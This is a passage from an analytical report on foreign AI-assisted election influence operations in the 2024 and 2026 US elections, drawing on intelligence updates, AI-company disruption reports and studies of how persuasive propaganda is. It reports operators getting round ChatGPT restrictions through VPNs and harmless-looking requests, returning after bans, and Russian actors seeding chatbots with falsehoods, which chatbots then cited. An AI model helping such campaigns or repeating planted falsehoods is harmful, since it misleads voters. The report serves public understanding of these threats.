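The pullback affected all three agencies that had testified. On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had handled much of the bureau's work with social media companies. She wrote in her memo that the aim was to free resources for more pressing priorities and to end the risk of "weaponization" and of abuses by prosecutors.

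CISA put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave that month and paused its election security work for a review. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had told senators at her confirmation hearing that the agency had strayed far from its mission by involving itself in misinformation.

The Foreign Malign Influence Center had organised the election work that Haines described. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the intelligence director, announced that she was dismantling it as a separate unit and moving its core functions elsewhere in ODNI. She called the centre redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech.

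The complaint about censorship has some basis, because the government reported posts to platforms, including some by Americans. Whether that practice was coercive is unresolved, since the Supreme Court rejected the main lawsuit in June 2024 for lack of standing. The complaint is much weaker against the 2024 joint statements, which named a foreign government and did not order any removals. King had asked for that kind of disclosure.

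Critics of the cuts replied that the foreign operations were continuing and that states could not replace federal intelligence. State officials and companies reported getting less federal help before the 2026 midterms, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026). DiMolfetta's sources described weakening cooperation while AI was making deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread.

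### Warnings in the 2026 midterms

Federal agencies still issued warnings in 2026. On 16 October the FBI and CISA jointly warned election officials, campaigns and voters about AI-powered cyberattacks (EconoTimes, *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms*, 2026). The FBI also warned of fraudsters who cloned candidates' voices to steal money and voter data (Markovic, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, 2026). Both warnings were general. At the hearing, James Lankford had told Haines that a general statement was no substitute for showing people a particular post and saying that Russia had made it, and she had promised to provide such examples.

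A video that called for a public warning appeared on X on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. In it, a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual assault. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, reports in the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that more than 850,000 people viewed the video on the first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika and other outside researchers connected it to Storm-1516, which had made a similar accusation against Walz two years earlier.

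Academics examined the videos. Hany Farid of Dartmouth College told the Associated Press that AI had probably generated the Talarico video, and that a second video, aimed at Sherrod Brown in Ohio, was a "fairly low-tech fake" that probably also involved AI. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that the accounts sharing the new videos had shared Storm-1516's earlier work. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), the AP story carried by MPR News, noted that CISA had publicly identified such videos in past elections. This time the agency did not respond to a request for comment.

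Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, were the first people with access to the intelligence to speak publicly. On 21 October they told reporters that Russia was running a misinformation campaign against Democratic candidates. They had asked Jay Clayton, the new intelligence director, for a briefing, but could reveal little of it because it was classified, according to *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Landay, 2026). Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reported that they said the classified report described Moscow's use of AI tools. The agencies had shared their judgment about Russia with Congress, but the public heard it second-hand from members of the party under attack. Rubio had predicted that voters would distrust a warning from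 such a source.

In *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico*, the newsletter writer Shalev (2026) looked for a statement naming Russia from the intelligence director, the FBI or CISA, and had found none by the night before the election. A newsletter's search is weak evidence that no such statement existed, but CISA's silence towards the AP also fits that conclusion. In 2024, the three agencies named Russia within about a day of the Pennsylvania and Georgia videos.

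Delay now also gives chatbots time to repeat false claims. On the morning after the Talarico video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated its accusation when asked about it, according to tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. Brandt said chatbots are especially likely to do this in the first hours, when they can find the false claim online but no authoritative rebuttal. An early official statement would give them a better source.

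By then, Democrats also feared that Trump himself might misuse a warning. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026) reported that they had "war-gamed" how to react if he alleged foreign interference in the midterms. The single designated official Rubio had wanted could have shortened the wait in October 2026, but would have served under a president whose claims about the election Democrats were preparing to dispute.

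## What foreign actors did with AI, and what it changed

At the hearing, the only detailed example Haines gave of AI in an election came from Slovakia. On 23 September 2024, an official from her office told reporters that "this is now happening here", according to Michigan Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024).

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) reported that Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Iran had used AI to write social media posts and articles for sham news sites, in English and Spanish. China had used AI news anchors and accounts with AI-made profile pictures to inflame arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, but the intelligence agencies knew of no Chinese AI operation aimed at an election result. In May, Haines had explicitly linked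 AI only to China, so anyone who took her testimony as a ranking of AI use would have wrongly placed China ahead of Russia.

The official who briefed reporters called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". Foreign governments would have run influence operations anyway, and AI helped them work faster. In CyberScoop's *Adversaries’ generative AI use isn’t fooling the masses* (2024), an official said that the fakes were less believable than one might expect and that software could often identify them. Officials would not discuss the scale or impact of the operations, partly because measuring them would mean monitoring speech that the First Amendment protects. The "accelerant" judgment was therefore about the production and quality of the content, and little can be inferred from it about whether the content changed anyone's mind.

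Some Russian operations did not rely on AI. In September 2024, ODNI judged that Russian operators had staged a video in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, of injuring her in a hit-and-run. That same month, prosecutors accused the Russian state broadcaster RT of funnelling nearly $10 million to pro-Trump influencers who already had followings. The influencers said they had not known where the money came from.

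### The three obstacles

ODNI said the risk from foreign AI content depended on whether its makers could overcome three obstacles, and the official told reporters that those makers were behind on all three.

The first obstacle is the restrictions built into commercial AI tools. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, design their models to refuse some requests and look for accounts that misuse them, so an operator has to get a usable answer without being banned. A government with its own sophisticated model would face neither problem, but building one is the second obstacle, since it takes expertise and a great deal of computing power. The third is finding people the content might sway and getting it in front of them.

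A government can use AI by reliably evading a company's restrictions or by building a good model of its own, and success at one makes the other less necessary. Neither gives it an audience, and Lee Foster made much the same point to CNN on the day of the hearing.

### One operation from each country

In July 2024 the Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts used by a Russian "bot farm", software that creates and runs fake social media personas in bulk. An RT editor organised its development, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the group that used it, with the Kremlin's approval and money. AI helped create the personas, many of which posed as Americans. The software, called Meliorator, had one tool for managing the personas and another for spreading material through them, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber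 Security's *Russian state-sponsored media organization leverages AI-enhanced Meliorator software*.

One persona, "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, posted a video of Vladimir Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Russian forces. Another supposed American replied to a federal candidate's posts with a video of Putin justifying the war in Ukraine. In these examples, AI created the personas, but they posted ordinary Kremlin material. The department gave no audience figure, and the posts it described dated from October and November 2023, so the case is weak evidence about the election. It does show that the interest in automation was not new, since the developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT.

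The Iranian case is closer to the election. In August 2024 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to an operation that Microsoft had named Storm-2035. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reports that the operators generated long articles for five websites, some posing as progressive news outlets and others as conservative ones, and short comments for a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. They produced some of the comments by asking the model to rewrite other users' posts. Most of the posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing the articles. It placed the operation at the low end of category 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an influence operation spreads.

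The operators seem to have wanted to look more successful than they were. According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), one of them asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's. OpenAI found no sign that the article appeared online.

China's Spamouflage network had been running since at least 2019. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) identified 15 of its accounts on X and one on TikTok that posed as Americans, along with a fake conservative news outlet called Harlan Report. The accounts attacked candidates from both parties. Graphika judged that AI had almost certainly generated some of the content, and Harlan Report had used a profile picture that was probably AI-made. The accounts gained little traction, but one Harlan Report video on TikTok mocking Biden drew 1.5 million views.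 Graphika did not say that AI had made the video, and the outlet usually added captions to footage from real news programmes.

Spamouflage's mistakes are also relevant to Haines's claim that AI makes attribution harder. One account posing as an American journalism student posted the Chinese words for "hydro bill", then deleted them. Other accounts asked questions in awkward English, such as "is the present America still our America?" A chatbot could have fixed the grammar but not kept an operator from posting to the wrong account. Graphika also relied on signs that have little to do with language, such as accounts repeatedly sharing the same posts.

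These cases offer little evidence that AI helped foreign operators gain an audience in 2024. But they are a biased sample, because investigators can only describe the operations they catch, and the ones they miss may be better. OpenAI's investigation drew on information Microsoft had published the week before. An AI company is also unlikely to see an operation that uses a competitor's model.

### How the country forecasts fared

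Haines's forecasts for the three countries mostly matched what ODNI reported over the following months. Russia remained the most active. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) added that Russia preferred Trump and was trying to help congressional candidates it expected to oppose aid to Ukraine.

China stayed out of the presidential race, as Haines had expected, but it tried to influence congressional races in which it saw a candidate as a threat to its interests, especially over Taiwan. In May Haines had talked about China promoting politicians it liked, and the later emphasis on those it disliked refined her account.

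Haines was right that Iran was growing more aggressive in sowing discord, but her forecast was too general. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) reported that the agencies had seen Iran working to influence the presidential election, probably because its leaders wanted to avoid a result that would raise tensions with the United States. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) said Iran was making a greater effort than in the past and cited its hacking and leaking of material from Trump's campaign. In October, ODNI said Iran preferred Harris.

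Haines had also warned that governments were hiring commercial firms. In July ODNI reported that Russia was using influence-for-hire companies to shape American opinion, and that Chinese government bodies had worked with a technology company to produce content more efficiently. A year later C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, said generative AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to offer such services, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). If he is right, generative AI and the use of commercial firms, which Haines had listed as separate trends, were reinforcing each other.

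By early September, ODNI had seen no foreign interference in the narrow sense, meaning attempts to disrupt the conduct of the election. This fits Easterly's confidence in the voting system.

The forecasts look accurate, but the same intelligence agencies produced both them and the findings. OpenAI and Graphika independently confirmed that Iran and China were active, but neither could confirm what the governments wanted. ODNI's October findings also predate the fake videos of the campaign's last weeks.

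### What researchers measured

Reports on banned accounts show how operators used AI, but not what would have happened without it. For that, researchers need a comparison.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DCWeekly.org, a site in a Russian-backed propaganda network that the BBC and Clemson University had exposed in December 2023. The site's operators began using AI partway through its life, so the researchers could compare its output before and after. They examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output doubled after the change, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. They also tested how people responded to articles from the two periods and found the later ones no less credible or persuasive, as Dolan (2025) reported in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing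 credibility*.

That is the best available support for Haines's claim about scale, since it comes from a working propaganda outlet rather than a laboratory. As with other before-and-after comparisons, something else may explain the change, such as the operators receiving more money or staff at about the time they adopted AI. Evidence from one site also cannot establish what happened at others, and doubling the number of articles does not necessarily double the number of readers.

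*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that compared real articles by foreign propagandists with articles on the same subjects by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the researchers generated three AI articles for each subject, so that no single output would count for too much, and discarded any that differed greatly in length from the human ones. They asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the propagandists' claims. Agreement was 24.4 per cent among people who had read no article on the subject, 47.4 per cent among those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent among those who had read GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions or picked the best outputs, the AI articles became more persuasive, and in some conditions they matched the originals.

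It made only a small difference whether a person or a machine wrote a given propaganda article, which is roughly what John Cornyn told the witnesses, but machine-written articles cost far less. GPT-3 is also far weaker than the models operators could use by 2026, so AI text can probably do more now than the experiment showed.

But the experiment put an article in front of every reader and asked for an opinion straight afterwards. Outside a survey, most people would never see the article, and those who did might forget it, hear the other side or distrust the website. People can also agree with a claim about foreign policy without changing their vote, and neither study measured votes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to tell whether any foreign campaign has swayed an election, because so many other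 things influence voters. American government investigations have therefore concentrated on how common the operations are and how they work.

### The obstacles in late 2026

Russia, China and Iran were all active again before the midterms of 3 November 2026. In mid-October, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with US intelligence who said Russia was the most aggressive and was trying to discredit lawmakers who supported Ukraine. They said China was concentrating on races that mattered to its relations with Washington, and Iran was attacking faith in the electoral system. They had seen no evidence of foreign attempts to interfere with voting systems. Warner and Jim Himes, in their October warning about Russia, also called China's efforts more targeted, according to DiMolfetta. These accounts largely match Haines's testimony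 two years earlier.

AI's role had grown, however. Drozdiak found that foreign operators were using ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large campaigns as well as to write for them, although it was unclear whether they were doing so for the midterms. Warner called this "a significant evolution in the threat", because the tools could help foreign actors choose their audiences and make their campaigns more effective.

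The restrictions in commercial tools have weakened the most visibly of the three obstacles. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, announced bans on two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that both groups had reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Many of their requests would have looked harmless. The Iranian group had ChatGPT polish articles and draft pitches to editors, and honest freelancers use it for the same tasks.

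Operators still struggle to avoid detection, but a ban may only interrupt them. Storm-2035 was back on ChatGPT within a year, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a second round of bans. In the newer Iranian operation, articles under the false names appeared from July 2025 to October 2026.

There is less evidence about whether governments have built sophisticated models of their own, but the known operators appear to have managed without them. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (Reader Supported News) reports that the campaign, Operation Overload, relied on free AI tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and almost none of the misuse involved the company's most powerful classes of model. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that Iranian state propagandists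 used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. A government's use of a private model would not appear in AI companies' records, so these reports can't rule it out, but they suggest that an operator in 2026 could do a great deal without one.

Targeting and spreading content are still the hardest parts, although the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October came closer to solving them than any the company had disrupted before. It ran a sham research institute in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. It mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, which the government had to deny. OpenAI rated the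 operation 5 out of 6. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, noted that few earlier operations had been rated above 1 or 2.

AI was not the main reason for that rating. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it for campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. They reached people through unwitting employees and real news coverage, methods much older than ChatGPT. OpenAI also saw that, across the 30 operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts.

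AI played a larger part in the Iranian operation. Its operators used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill of Clemson, one of the researchers on the DCWeekly study, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The operators' mass-produced social media comments drew little response, much as Storm-2035's had in 2024.

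Operators with an established network can also reach viewers quickly, as happened with the Talarico video in October 2026. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, worried more about AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. He told Drozdiak that the agents could now handle an entire campaign, from scouting the audience to distributing the fakes.

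Foreign actors can also reach voters through chatbots, which people choose to consult. CASM Technology, a research laboratory, found that Russian actors had deliberately targeted chatbots. In a July 2026 report for the think tank Demos, it said that chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. Roughly half of American adults now use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center, but the test does not show how many of them asked such questions or believed the answers.
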